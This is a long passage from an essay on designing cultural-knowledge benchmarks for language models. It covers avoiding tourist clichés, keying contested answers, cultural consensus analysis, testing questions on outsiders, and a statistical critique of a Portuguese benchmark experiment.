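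Every visitor to Lisbon for the Saint Anthony festival in June can smell the sardines, so a question about them tests what a tourist would know. Another custom of the June festivals is to give someone a *manjerico*, a small pot of basil, often with a short verse on a paper flag. Asking for the plant's name still tests only a marker. A better question asks how to smell it. Children learn from adults to touch the leaves and then smell their hand, because the plant is said to wither if you put your nose to it. The question can include the word *manjerico*, which points to Portugal but does not give away the answer.

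Guidebooks to Coimbra describe the black academic dress, so the first question is easy for anyone who has read one. The rule that students should never wash their capes is less familiar to visitors, but also to Portuguese people who did not go to university, and nine undergraduates might not notice this. If only graduates can answer the question about washing the cape, the builder should treat it as a question about student life.

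**New Year in Greece.** The question in BLEnD can be answered with a list, mostly of things found in guidebooks. Asking what people hide in the *vasilopita*, the New Year's cake, gives a single answer, but people in several countries hide something in a cake around New Year. The order of the slices is a better subject. In many families, the person who cuts the cake sets aside the first slice for Christ, and others for the Virgin Mary, Saint Basil and the house, before anyone at the table gets one. A further question could ask who gets the luck if the coin is in the slice for the house, which is everyone who lives there. Some families begin with Saint Basil, however, or leave out one of the slices, so a Greek whose answer differs from the key may be correctly describing what happens at home.

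## Setting the answer key when members disagree

An answer key can create a stereotype even when the question's writer had none in mind. A key that lists only "Christ" for the first slice of the New Year's cake would mark some Greek families' answers wrong. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) asks which utensils Chinese people usually use, and a key with only "chopsticks" would have the same fault. Under strict scoring, a model that gave only this stereotypical answer would score higher than one that also named the spoon. Developers who trained their models to do well on the test would then be training them to leave out the spoon.

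Most cultural benchmarks carry some risk of hiding disagreement within a group. Wu and colleagues classed 102 of the 105 datasets they examined (97.1%) as majority-focused, meaning that they score replies against what is typical of a group. These include some datasets whose builders consulted several annotators. Hardly any benchmarks compare a model's answers with the whole spread of people's answers. *MSQA* (2026), a set of 1,064 questions tested on 21 recent models, scores each reply by whether it contains the accepted answer, even for its 186 questions on social norms and customs.

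### The making of CulturalBench

CulturalBench's question writers started with observations from their own lives, such as that Singaporeans reserve seats with a packet of tissues. Their instructions were to describe what made their culture different from mainstream American culture, perhaps by thinking of culture shock or things that would surprise Americans. Such prompts tend to collect what an American visitor would notice. A chatbot then turned each observation into a question with one right answer and three wrong ones that would fit another culture better. The writers could try the question on GPT-3.5 and revise it to make it harder.

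Chiu and colleagues collected over 3,600 questions and kept the roughly 3,000 that concerned a particular country or region. Five people from each place answered them. They could tick more than one option, or reply that they did not know or that no option was right. A question stayed in only if at least four of the five ticked the same option. This left 1,696 questions, of which 142 have more than one accepted answer.

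The benchmark has two versions. In the Easy version, a model picks one of four options. In the Hard version, it gets each option separately, labels it true or false, and scores the point only if all four labels are correct. For the utensils question, it has to label both chopsticks and spoons true and the rest false. Random guessing scores 25% on Easy and about 6% on Hard.

On the Hard version, models averaged 50% on questions with one accepted answer and 21% on questions with several, while the gap for people was only six points. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models choose the most typical answer and reject the others. That is plausible, but the comparison with people isn't quite fair, because people saw all four options together and knew they could tick several, while models judged each option alone. A model asked whether "spoon" is the answer to what Chinese people usually use could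 reasonably say no. There are also exceptions, such as Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model. On the questions about China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, it correctly answered 7 of the 10 with several answers but only 55% of the others.

The researchers also tried a program that ignored the question and picked the option closest in meaning to the country's name, using a standard measure of how related two texts are. It scored 40% on Easy. Some of this success must come from the wrong options, which the chatbot wrote to fit other places, but the result still suggests that many accepted answers are things people already connect with the country.

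OpenAI's o1 did best of the 29 models in the paper, scoring 90% on Easy and 61% on Hard. Newer models have long since replaced all 29, so these figures are out of date. In mid-2026, Wizwand's *Cultural alignment*, a web page that tracks published results, listed top scores of 91% and 64%. Both scores came from methods for training models on cultural material, so they do not show how well the leading models of 2026 would do.

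The human score of 92.4% is weaker evidence for the questions than it looks. It probably comes from the same five annotators whose votes set the answer key. If so, a high score was nearly guaranteed, because the builders had already removed every question on which fewer than four of the five agreed.

### Who may speak for a group

Five annotators can easily agree on an answer that divides the country. Suppose 60% of a culture's members would choose a certain answer, and a builder picks five members at random. The chance that at least four of them choose it is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵, or about 34%. About a third of such questions would therefore pass CulturalBench's filter, even though four in ten members disagree with the answer. With 20 annotators and the same 80% threshold, only about 5% would pass.

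Real annotators are also more alike than a random sample. CulturalBench recruited its annotators through Prolific, and none of those for East, South or Southeast Asia was 60 or older. In North Africa, 99% were under 40 and at least half were students. Annotators answered in English. They had to have the right nationality and to have lived mainly in the place before they were 18, but they could have emigrated since.

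AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that an annotator's choices reflect that person's own relationship with a tradition, which depends on things like class, generation and religion. Annotators are still useful, since a person can know the customs of people unlike themselves. But a builder should publish who the annotators were, and should recruit people who differ in age, region and schooling before adding more of the same kind.

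Annotators also need to belong to the group that the question is about, which is often smaller than a country. Some of CulturalBench's questions about Wales failed the first vote because people from elsewhere in the United Kingdom did not know the answers. The builders put such questions to a second vote among people living in Wales. They could do this only for the United Kingdom and the United States, because the recruitment platform Prolific doesn't sort people finely enough by location in other countries.

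In other countries, questions about local customs probably dropped out unless the custom was famous. One question that remained was how young Yoruba people in Nigeria traditionally greet their elders, with the answer that men prostrate themselves and women kneel. The builders recruited Nigerians in general, so some of the votes may have come from people who know this custom only by reputation. Yoruba people may well agree with those voters, but the builders would have to ask some of them to find out.

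### Ways to key a contested question

How to handle a disagreement depends on why annotators disagree, which the votes alone do not show. A builder can find out by asking annotators to explain their choice in a sentence. The table lists the likely reasons and a suitable response to each.

| Why annotators disagree | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The question is vague | What do people usually say about politics? | Drop it |
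| Some do not know | A Welsh custom, put to Londoners | Ask people who would know |
| Several answers are right | Chopsticks and spoons | Accept all of them |
| Families or individuals differ | Who gets the first slice | Record how common each answer is |
| Regions or generations differ | Sauce or vinegar on chips | Write a key for each group |
| People argue about what is right | Whether a couple should marry in church | Record the dispute |

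**Dropping the question** is the easiest response, and it keeps models from losing points over a bad key. CulturalBench's filter removed more than four in ten of the questions that reached it. But this approach discards questions that reveal a real difference between north and south along with those that are just vague. The remaining questions are ones that nearly everybody in the country answers the same way, which favours national symbols and things people learn at school.

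**Accepting several answers** is fairer when more than one is right. BLEnD accepts an answer if even one annotator gave it. Requiring two would exclude some clichés that only one annotator gave, but also some good answers. If the scoring program only searches for an accepted answer, a model can list ten guesses and earn the point for one of them. CulturalBench's Hard version prevents this by requiring the model to reject the wrong options too.

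**Weighting answers by frequency** in the obvious way, by giving each answer credit equal to its share, rewards a model that knows only the most common custom. Suppose that out of 100 Greek families (the figures are invented) 60 give the first slice to Christ, 25 to Saint Basil and 15 to the house. "Christ" then earns 0.60 points and "Saint Basil" 0.25. A model that always answers "Christ" averages 0.60, while a model that varies its answers in the same proportions as the families averages 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15², or about 0.45.

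To avoid this, the builder can ask the model the same question many times and compare its spread of answers with the families'. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common measure where lower is better, is 0 when two spreads are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The model that always answers "Christ" gets 0.24, and the model that varies its answers in the same proportions as the families gets 0. But a model that picks its answer at random doesn't help a person who asks the question once. A good reply would be that the first slice usually goes to Christ, though some families start with Saint Basil. Comparing spreads makes more sense for surveys of opinion, and it needs far more than five respondents, since with five every share is a multiple of 20%.

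**Keying by region or generation** means naming the group in the question, as in "What does an Edinburgh chip shop offer you with the salt?" Wu and colleagues discuss a clock maker who wants to sell in Taiwan. They prefer advice that explains how much different groups still observe the taboo on giving clocks, as well as the standard advice never to give one as a gift, which exists because "giving a clock" in Chinese sounds like seeing someone off to their death. A benchmark builder could ask Taiwanese people in their twenties and their seventies whether they would mind getting a clock, and write a separate answer key for each group. However, every extra group needs its own annotators, and "older Taiwanese avoid clocks" is still a generic statement, like "Taiwanese avoid clocks."

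AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend **recording the dispute**. They want benchmark builders to keep the annotators' reasons, let community members say which disagreements matter, and check later whether views have changed. In a test, the accepted answer could be that people disagree, along with the main positions and who tends to hold them. Marking such an answer would require a list of criteria like IndQA's.

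Recording the dispute is the only one of these responses that tests whether a model knows that a subject is touchy. People learn this from experiences such as a family argument about a church wedding, and guidebooks seldom mention it. A model could get credit without this knowledge by answering "it varies" to every question. The builder can prevent that by including questions that have a settled answer and giving no credit for hedging on those.

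### Recovering the key from agreement

When annotators disagree, it would help to know which of them to trust. Anthropologists have a method for this, the cultural consensus model. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed it in *Culture as Consensus* for researchers who know neither the right answers nor which of the people they interview know them. The University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* compares the method to recovering a test's lost answer key from the test-takers' answers.

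The idea is that people who know a subject give the same answers, while people who don't know it make different guesses. Romney and colleagues give the example of questions about tennis, on which players would agree with each other more than non-players would. They also cite a study of the Aguaruna, a people of the Peruvian Amazon, in which an anthropologist led informants through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. The informants who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he repeated the test, which suggests that they knew the plants.

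The model rests on three assumptions:

- **Common truth.** Each question has one right answer, and it is the same for all the informants.
- **Independence.** Nobody copies. Two informants' answers resemble each other only because each is close to the truth.
- **Equal difficulty.** Each informant has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question. This chance, from 0 to 1, is the informant's competence, D.

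Informants who do not know an answer pick one of the L options at random. So two informants can match in two ways. Both may know the answer, which happens with probability D₁D₂. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and a guess matches the other person's answer one time in L. The share of questions on which they match, m, should therefore be about

m = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / L

Solving this for D₁D₂ removes the matches that are due to luck. The result is the corrected agreement, m*:

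m* = (Lm − 1) / (L − 1) = D₁D₂

When questions have two options, people who agree on half of them have a chance-corrected agreement of 0, because they would be expected to agree that often by tossing coins. Open questions have so many possible answers that the correction hardly changes anything.

Suppose three informants, Ana, Bruno and Clara, answer a set of questions with four options each.

| Pair | Raw agreement (m) | Corrected agreement (m*) |
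|---|---|---|
| Ana and Bruno | 0.67 | (4 × 0.67 − 1) / 3 = 0.56 |
| Ana and Clara | 0.61 | (4 × 0.61 − 1) / 3 = 0.48 |
| Bruno and Clara | 0.565 | (4 × 0.565 − 1) / 3 = 0.42 |

We can calculate each member's competence without knowing any of the right answers, because each corrected figure is the product of two members' competences. Multiplying the two figures that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so her competence is 0.8. Bruno's is then 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7, and Clara's is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6.

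The builder then weights each member's vote by competence. Ana should be right 85% of the time, since she knows 80% of the answers and guesses correctly on a quarter of the rest. The figures for Bruno and Clara are 77.5% and 70%. If Ana chooses one option and the other two choose the same alternative, the probability that Bruno and Clara are right is about 79%, against 19% for Ana. With a threshold of, say, 95%, the builder would treat this question as unsettled and look into it.

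Three informants give three equations in three unknowns, which can be solved for almost any data. With more informants there are more equations than unknowns, and researchers use factor analysis to find the competences that fit best. To check that a shared key exists, they usually use the same analysis to test whether the strongest pattern of agreement is at least three times as strong as the next, as they do with free lists. No informant's competence should be negative either.

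Romney and colleagues tested the method by giving 41 students 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions whose answers were known. The strongest pattern in the answers was over five times as strong as the next. The students' estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with their real scores, and the recovered key was right on 39 of the 40 questions. With only four students, two good and two poor, the method still got 37 right. The one error in the key from all 41 students was on whether the star of *Spartacus* had the last name Burton, which most students believed, though the star was Kirk Douglas.

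If the check fails, the informants may belong to groups with different answer keys. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a later version of the model that allows for several shared answer keys. A builder who suspects that young and old informants differ can also run the analysis on each group separately. But the check covers the whole set of questions, so a set can pass when informants agree on 90 questions and split evenly on the other 10.

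The word "competence" can also mislead, because the score measures agreement with the other informants. A member of a minority with its own customs therefore looks ignorant, and that person's answers count for less in the key. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the method to World Values Survey answers from ten countries, together with answers from ten language models prompted to respond for each country. On some subjects the models scored as more competent than the people who live there, which, as the researchers point out, means only that the models' answers were closer to the majority's.

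Their study also shows a risk in using language models as annotators to save money. The models agreed with each other more than the people did on religious values, corruption, and science and technology. Their shared answers matched the people's on at least 80% of the questions about religious values and about corruption, but on less than half of those about science and technology. A panel of models can therefore agree strongly on the wrong key. This is not surprising, because the method needs informants who answer independently, and the models are trained on much of the same text.

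### Agreement on a cliché

People can fail the test of independence too. If asked which hat French men wear, a group of French informants might all choose the beret because they know the same stereotype. The consensus model would treat their agreement as a sign of knowledge and accept "beret" with high confidence, so a cliché that every member recognises is more likely to pass than almost any other answer.

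This matters less for questions about rules than for questions about habits. A rule of manners exists only while people hold to it, so if everyone in a town states the same rule, that is the rule there. But they may all be wrong about a habit, as most of the students were about *Spartacus*. For documented facts, a builder should look up the answer.

Even a correct consensus shows only that members share an answer, so they have to rate importance separately. The consensus model would accept an answer about the height of Lisbon's apartment buildings as readily as one about what to say to a widow at a funeral. A question's difficulty doesn't indicate its importance either. *MSQA* notes that its hardest questions are there to stretch the models, and that their difficulty does not make them socially important.

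## Trying the questions out on models and outsiders

Members of the culture can agree on an answer that tourists also know. To catch such questions, the builder has to try them on outsiders as well as members, and then on models. People should go first so that the builder can choose the final questions without seeing which ones favour a particular model.

A trial could have three stages:

1. At least 30 members answer from memory, in their own language. None of them should have written the questions.
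2. At least 30 outsiders answer the same questions from memory, in translation and with the country named.
3. Each model answers every question twice, once with a plain prompt (the question alone) and once with a context prompt, which adds an instruction naming the culture to assume.

Outsiders need to be told which country a question is about. A Korean asked "Who was the first king?" might well name a Korean king, which would not measure their knowledge of Portugal. People who have spent a week in Lisbon are a stricter test of whether a question is touristic than people who have never thought about Portugal. Everyone should write their own answers, because guessing from a list hides part of the difference between groups. With four options, guessing shrinks a 40-point difference in knowledge to 30 points.

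The builder can then calculate each question's item discrimination, which is the share of members who answered correctly minus the share of outsiders who did. *Criterion-Referenced Language Testing* (2002), a textbook, calls the same calculation the difference index and uses it to compare people who have mastered a skill with people who have not.

The figures in this table are invented. The outsiders are people who have visited Lisbon once.

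| Question | Members right | Outsiders right | Item discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the traditional urban song of Lisbon? | 98% | 90% | 0.08 |
| Who founded *Diário de Notícias*? | 6% | 1% | 0.05 |
| How many electrons does nitrogen have? | 45% | 45% | 0.00 |
| Who was the first king? | 92% | 12% | 0.80 |
| How should you smell a *manjerico*? | 70% | 4% | 0.66 |
| What do people usually have for lunch? (key: sardines) | 15% | 55% | −0.40 |

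The fado question scores near zero because almost everyone knows the answer, and the newspaper question because almost nobody does, so the builder needs to look at both shares as well as the difference. A negative score usually means there is a problem with the answer key, as in the lunch question, where the key contains the visitors' idea of a Portuguese lunch. The University of Delaware advises teachers to delete any classroom test item that scores below −0.10 on a similar index.

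With 30 people in each group, a discrimination of 0.5 is accurate to within about 0.2. That is enough to tell the fado question from the *manjerico* question, but not to rank the *manjerico* question against the one about the king. A set of 300 questions would need 18,000 answers, so the builder would have to recruit 360 people if each answered 50 questions.

The index also depends on who takes part. In *A latent trait look at pretest-posttest validation of criterion-referenced test items*, van der Linden (1981) made this objection to indices that subtract one group's share of right answers from another's. The fado question might score 0.08 with visitors to Lisbon and 0.60 with people in rural Korea, so a builder should describe the outsiders when publishing the figures.

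A builder who keeps only the questions with the highest discrimination can also overstate the difference between members and outsiders. Cambridge University Press' *Sample report*, about reading tests for students of English, expects much larger gains when testers select items this way, even though the students will not have learned any more. Some questions also show high discrimination by luck. To report the difference accurately, the builder has to try the selected questions on new people.

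### Trials with real people

Few builders of cultural benchmarks have tested outsiders. *Kalahi* (2024), a Filipino benchmark about what people would do in particular situations, had Filipinos answer its questions. They scored 89.1% on average, and at least two of three chose the expected answer in 94.7% of cases. This is good evidence that the answer key is right. But people in Canada or Kenya might choose the same answers, and without testing some of them nobody can tell how specific the questions are to the Philippines.

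In *Evaluating Visual and Cultural Interpretation*, Park, Baek and colleagues (2024) compared Koreans with non-Koreans. Their benchmark, K-Viscuit, consists of multiple-choice questions about pictures of Korean food, drink, clothes, celebrations, architecture and similar things. On a sample of 50 questions, 20 Koreans averaged 80.2% and 14 non-Koreans averaged 47.0%. Because people could guess among four options, the difference in knowledge was probably closer to 44 points than 33.

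This result is evidence against rejecting questions by topic. K-Viscuit is mostly about the visible markers that critics associate with touristic clichés, yet the non-Koreans did much worse than the Koreans. Some individual questions could still be clichés, since non-Koreans could average 47% even if nearly all of them got the same dozen questions right.

A more informative trial concerns *taarof*, the Iranian custom of ritual politeness. For example, a passenger should insist on paying when a taxi driver offers a free ride. In *We Politely Insist*, Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) gave 30 short scenarios to 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers and 11 non-Iranians. Some scenarios called for taarof, and in others it would have been out of place.

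| Group | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |

The scenarios without taarof served as a control. Native speakers led non-Iranians by only 9 points on those, so their lead of almost 40 points on the others is unlikely to come from better reading or more effort. A test of Portuguese culture could include some general knowledge questions for the same purpose. Adding heritage speakers also helps, because their results suggest how much people can learn at home and how much they learn only by living in the country. The taarof figures are rough, though, because each group had 11 people.

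### The Portuguese experiment

Branco and colleagues tested their writing rules on models instead of people. They compared two sets of questions in Portuguese, the 327 in Tuguesice-PT and the 232 in BLEnD-PT, which represents the usual way of building a benchmark. To make BLEnD-PT, they translated some of BLEnD's questions by machine and corrected the result by hand. The people who had checked the students' questions then supplied the Portuguese answers.

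The most important models in the comparison were two pairs, each consisting of one of Meta's Llama models and a version that researchers trained further (fine-tuned) on European Portuguese. The fine-tuned versions are Gervásio 70B and Gervásio 8B, where the number gives the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. If a test can detect knowledge of Portuguese culture, each Gervásio model should beat the Llama model it came from. The other three models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral 24B and Sabiá 7B, which its developers fine-tuned for Brazilian Portuguese.

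The context prompt told each model to assume it was a Portuguese person born and raised in Portugal, and that the question was about Portugal. Branco and colleagues call this prompt an "oracle" because it supplies information missing from the question. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Tuguesice-PT, plain | Tuguesice-PT, context | BLEnD-PT, plain | BLEnD-PT, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.78 | 77.68 | 55.17 | 54.74 |
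| Gervásio 70B | 39.76 | 60.86 | 51.72 | 53.45 |
| Llama 70B | 25.69 | 63.30 | 50.00 | 51.29 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.60 | 57.19 | 43.97 | 46.98 |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.31 | 38.53 | 41.81 | 42.67 |
| Llama 8B | 9.79 | 40.37 | 40.52 | 43.97 |
| Sabiá 7B | 7.95 | 27.83 | 19.83 | 31.03 |

On the plain prompt, Gervásio 70B scored 14.07 points higher than Llama 70B on Tuguesice-PT but only 1.72 points higher on BLEnD-PT. Branco and colleagues conclude that questions written under their rules distinguish better between models. They add that Tuguesice-PT will stay useful for longer, because the best score on the plain prompt was 39.76%, compared with 55.17% on BLEnD-PT.

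These models are old by late 2026. The public leaderboard, PORTULAN CLARIN's *CLARIN-PT-LDB*, lists the same plain scores for five of them and gives the Llama versions as 3.3 and 3.1, both from 2024. The researchers also ran the open models in a compressed form, and Gemini with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best current models know about Portugal, but they are still useful for comparing the two sets of questions.

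### How solid the gap is

The gap at 70B is 46 questions out of 327, which is very unlikely to be luck. If we treat the two models' results as independent samples, the gap is about 3.9 standard errors. A standard error measures how much a result typically varies by chance, and researchers usually want a difference of at least two. Because both models answered the same questions, it would be better to look only at the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. The paper does not give those counts, but the gap would still be about 3.1 standard errors even in the least favourable case, where the two models never got the same question right.

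The smaller pair of models does not show the same result. At 8B, the gap is 1.52 points on Tuguesice-PT (five questions) and 1.29 points on BLEnD-PT (three questions). The five-question gap is about 0.6 standard errors, and equally good models would often differ by that much.

The claim about discriminative power also concerns the difference between the two sets, which is less certain than the result on either set alone. At 70B, the gap is 12.35 points larger on Tuguesice-PT than on BLEnD-PT, with a standard error of about 5.9 points. This difference only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it is based on a single pair of models.

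Some of the obvious doubts about that pair are minor. On the leaderboard, Gervásio 70B scores 82.04% on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and Llama scores 81.67%, so Gervásio probably didn't do better just because it is a better model in general. Three of the people who built Tuguesice-PT also helped to build Gervásio. Nothing suggests that any test questions got into its training, but it would be worth repeating the comparison with a model from another team.

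### Knowing the answer or assuming the country

The results with the context prompt fit the conclusion less well. Gervásio 70B lost its lead once the researchers told the models to assume a Portuguese context. The table shows the fine-tuned model's score minus the base model's, in percentage points, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Size | Tuguesice-PT, plain | Tuguesice-PT, context | BLEnD-PT, plain | BLEnD-PT, context |
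|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | +14.07 (46) | −2.44 (−8) | +1.72 (4) | +2.16 (5) |
| 8B | +1.52 (5) | −1.84 (−6) | +1.29 (3) | −1.30 (−3) |

With the context prompt, all the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The simplest explanation is that Llama 70B could answer about as many of the questions correctly as Gervásio 70B but, when the prompt didn't mention Portugal, more often answered for some other country. Fine-tuning on European Portuguese seems to have changed which country the model answered for by default and added little knowledge of Portugal that these questions could detect.

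The context score shows roughly how many of the answers a model has learned. Dividing the plain score by the context score gives the share of those answers that the model produces without being told the country, assuming that any question it gets right with the plain prompt it would also get right with the context prompt. This share is 65% for Gervásio 70B, 46% for Gemini, 41% for Llama 70B and 27% for Mistral. Gemini had by far the highest context score, but its plain score was still below Gervásio's.

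Silva, Gomes and Branco (2026), in *CLARIN-PT-LDB*, accept that the two prompts test different things. They write that a question that names Portugal shows only whether a model knows the answer, while they want to test whether the model is aligned with Portuguese culture. Their example is "What is the capital?", which a model could answer in Portuguese with Lisbon or Brasília, and they treat its choice as evidence of bias.

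It is reasonable to want this information, but "alignment with a culture" is an odd name for the plain score. The rules require answers that differ in other Portuguese-speaking countries, so a model with a perfect plain score would give the wrong answer to nearly every Brazilian who asked the same questions. Another sample question in the paper is "What is the longest bridge?", and a model that names the longest bridge in the world has made no mistake about Portugal.

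The context prompt is an imperfect measure of knowledge too, because it also includes instructions to use the vocabulary of Portugal and to assume the currency is the euro. These instructions make the reply more likely to contain the exact word in the answer key, which may partly explain why Sabiá, the Brazilian model, gained 11 points on BLEnD-PT even though those questions generally name the country already. A better context prompt would include only the fact that the question is about Portugal.

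### Two sets that differ in almost everything

BLEnD-PT's questions tend to name the country, so its plain prompt is in effect a context prompt, which also undermines the main comparison. The extra instruction changed the score by less than four points for six of the seven models. This mainly shows that telling a model the country a second time makes little difference, though Branco and colleagues take it as a sign that the usual benchmarks hide a lack of alignment. When models are told the country in both sets, neither set separates Gervásio from Llama.

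The claim that Tuguesice-PT is harder also depends on leaving the country out of the prompt. With the context prompt, Gemini got 77.68% on Tuguesice-PT and 54.74% on BLEnD-PT, so the set that supposedly contains more clichés was much harder for it. This may be because the BLEnD-PT answer key lists only some of the reasonable answers, so even a model that knows Portugal well loses points. Testing Portuguese people would settle this. If they also got about 55% on BLEnD-PT, the questions or the key would be at fault. The paper reports no human scores for either set, so we also don't know whether the Tuguesice-PT questions meet the rule that everyone who grew up in Portugal can answer them.

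Tuguesice-PT separates models more than BLEnD-PT does, even when the prompt tells them which country to assume. With that prompt, Gemini beat Llama 70B by 14.38 points on Tuguesice-PT and by 3.45 on BLEnD-PT, and the best and worst models were about 50 points apart on Tuguesice-PT and 24 on BLEnD-PT. This is some evidence in favour of Tuguesice-PT, but stronger models do better on almost any test of facts. To show that the spread reflects knowledge of Portugal, the researchers would have to compare it with the spread on similar questions about another country.

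The rule that chatbots should ideally fail a question can also create a gap in scores between two equally good models. Suppose two models can each answer half the questions correctly, but not the same half. If a writer keeps only questions that one model fails, that model scores 0% and the other scores about 50%. Llama probably makes many of the same mistakes as ChatGPT, including a tendency to answer for Brazil or the United States. Gervásio might share fewer of them. The paper does not report how many questions the students tried on a chatbot, so the size of this effect is unknown.

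| | Tuguesice-PT | BLEnD-PT |
|---|---|---|
| Where the questions came from | Portuguese students | Writers in other countries, then translation |
| Names the country | No | Usually |
| Type of answer | One documented fact | Often what people usually do |
| Answer must differ in Brazil | Yes | No |
| Writers preferred questions that chatbots fail | Yes | No |

Any of these differences could affect the scores. Nobody coded either set for touristic clichés, so the experiment cannot show how much clichés contribute. It does support the narrower conclusion that leaving out the country lowers scores a great deal and changes the ranking of the models.

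### The gap between implicit and explicit context

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in other languages. They call it the explicit–implicit localization gap, the difference between a model's answers when the prompt states where the user lives and when the language is the only clue. In their example, GPT-4o was asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is and answered "orange", as an American would. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green".

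The researchers asked seven models questions with two options, one of them American, in English and in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali. They compared scores on English questions that began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" with scores on questions in the local language that named no country. The gap was above 10 points for most models, including 37 points for the 8B version of Llama 3.1 and 20 for the 70B version.

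This measure changes both the language and the context, so part of the gap may come from models being worse at Bengali than at English, particularly in the 68-point gap for one small model. The Portuguese experiment avoids this problem because its questions are in Portuguese under both prompts, and it still shows gains of 20 to 42 points.

Veselovsky and colleagues also tried putting a single word from the culture before the question, such as the name of a dish, a city or a currency. The gap shrank sharply for every model and language. This supports the rule against proper names in Tuguesice-PT. It also means that a model can infer the country from a question containing the word *bacalhau*, so a benchmark full of dishes and festivals will make models look better at recognising the user's culture than they are with ordinary questions about school or taxes.

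A context prompt can bring out clichés too. The researchers had models write short stories with and without a stated country. Another model judged the stories with a stated country to be more stereotyped, and they were also more alike. If the same is true of short answers, a context prompt will raise scores most on questions whose accepted answer is a cliché. The builder could check this by having members read the wrong answers from each prompt and count the stereotyped ones.

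Newer models also tend to assume a country. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages without naming a country, such as what the emergency phone number or the drinking age is. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In languages other than English, half of the replies contained the American answer, about twice as many as expected if models had no preference. Many of these replies also gave the local answer, but in 6.5% of all replies the American answer replaced it.

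Among countries that share a language, the models favoured those with more speakers. In Portuguese, they favoured Brazil over Portugal, which fits the low plain scores on Tuguesice-PT. One of the 44 questions asks whether the national football team has ever won the World Cup, and Branco and colleagues use almost the same question as an example of a good one. The answer is yes for Brazil and no for Portugal, so a model's reply shows which country it assumed but very little about what it knows.

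A question's language can be a stronger clue when it points mostly to one country. When Sadr and colleagues translated their taarof scenarios from English into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6% and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English version hardly affected the larger models. Effects found for Portuguese, which most of its speakers use outside Portugal, may therefore not hold for Icelandic or Japanese.

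Real conversations often contain clues to the user's country besides the language. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations in which the user mentions something local, such as a French shop, and then asks for a temperature, distance or price. The best models of each family identified the user's country about 80% of the time after one such clue and almost always after two. But they gave the answer in that country's units much less often. Instructing a model to work out the user's background before answering closed most of this gap, especially for larger models.

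Gemini's score in the Portuguese experiment might therefore have been higher with its reasoning switched on. The study also suggests a third trial condition, between the plain prompt and the context prompt, in which the user could mention a Lisbon tram or a Portuguese bank a few lines before asking the question. This is closer to how people use chatbots than either of the others.

### A design that would isolate the clichés

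To test whether touristic clichés reduce discriminative power, researchers need questions that differ in how familiar they are to outsiders and in little else. The same writers could produce pairs of questions on the same subject, such as what people eat at the feast of Saint Anthony and which plant they give each other at it. Each question should have one short factual answer that nearly all members of the culture know. A trial with outsiders would then show which question in each pair is the cliché. Nobody should try the questions on a chatbot until the set is final.

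Each question would appear in two versions, one that names the country and one that does not. In *Nunchi-Bench* (2025), a test about Korean superstitions, most questions already come in versions that identify the people as Korean and versions that do not, in both Korean and English. If clichés are the problem, the model that knows the culture better should have a larger lead on the unfamiliar questions than on the clichéd ones, including when both kinds of question name the country.

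The version without the country also needs fairer scoring. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) asks the same question for two countries with different answers and checks whether the model's answer changes with the country. A program could ask in Portuguese who the first head of state was, once in a conversation with someone from Porto and once with someone from Recife in Brazil, and give the point only if both answers are right. A model that always assumes Portugal would then do no better than one that always assumes Brazil.

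Finally, the researchers need two models that differ in what they know. The results with the context prompt suggest that Gervásio and Llama may not, and no test can separate models with the same knowledge. Mukherjee and colleagues trained their own small models from scratch on the same news articles, with and without country labels, so they knew how the models differed. Researchers could train one model with Portuguese local news and another without it. It would be cheaper to compare people who grew up in Portugal with people who have never lived there, since the first group certainly knows more about life in the country.

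The set would have to be fairly large. With 300 clichés and 300 matching questions, and models that get about half of them right, the difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of almost 6 points. An effect smaller than about 12 points could easily be chance, although comparing the models question by question would probably detect smaller effects.

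## Testing priorities, situations and judgement instead of facts

A model can answer every question in a good factual benchmark and still write about a culture in tourist clichés. It may answer correctly when asked who gets the first slice of the *vasilopita*, yet fill a story about a family in Athens with smashed plates. Factual questions test recall, so they can't show which subjects a model includes unprompted, whether it adapts to a user who doesn't fit the common picture of a country, or whether a member of the culture would find a long reply natural.

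Factual questions are still the better choice when a benchmark builder only wants to test what a model knows about a culture. They cost little, anyone can rerun them, and people who dispute a score can look up the answer. A builder who wants to know more can compare what models emphasize about a culture with what its members emphasize, ask about situations where the culture matters, or have members judge open-ended answers. Each of these methods gives up some scale or repeatability.

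### What models stress and what members stress

MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues compared the survey answers they had sorted by subject with what models write about the same nine countries. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku 85 prompts about each country, five times each, which produced 425 replies per country from each model. Most of the prompts reworded requests such as "Tell me everything you know about Japan," and only about a fifth mentioned culture.

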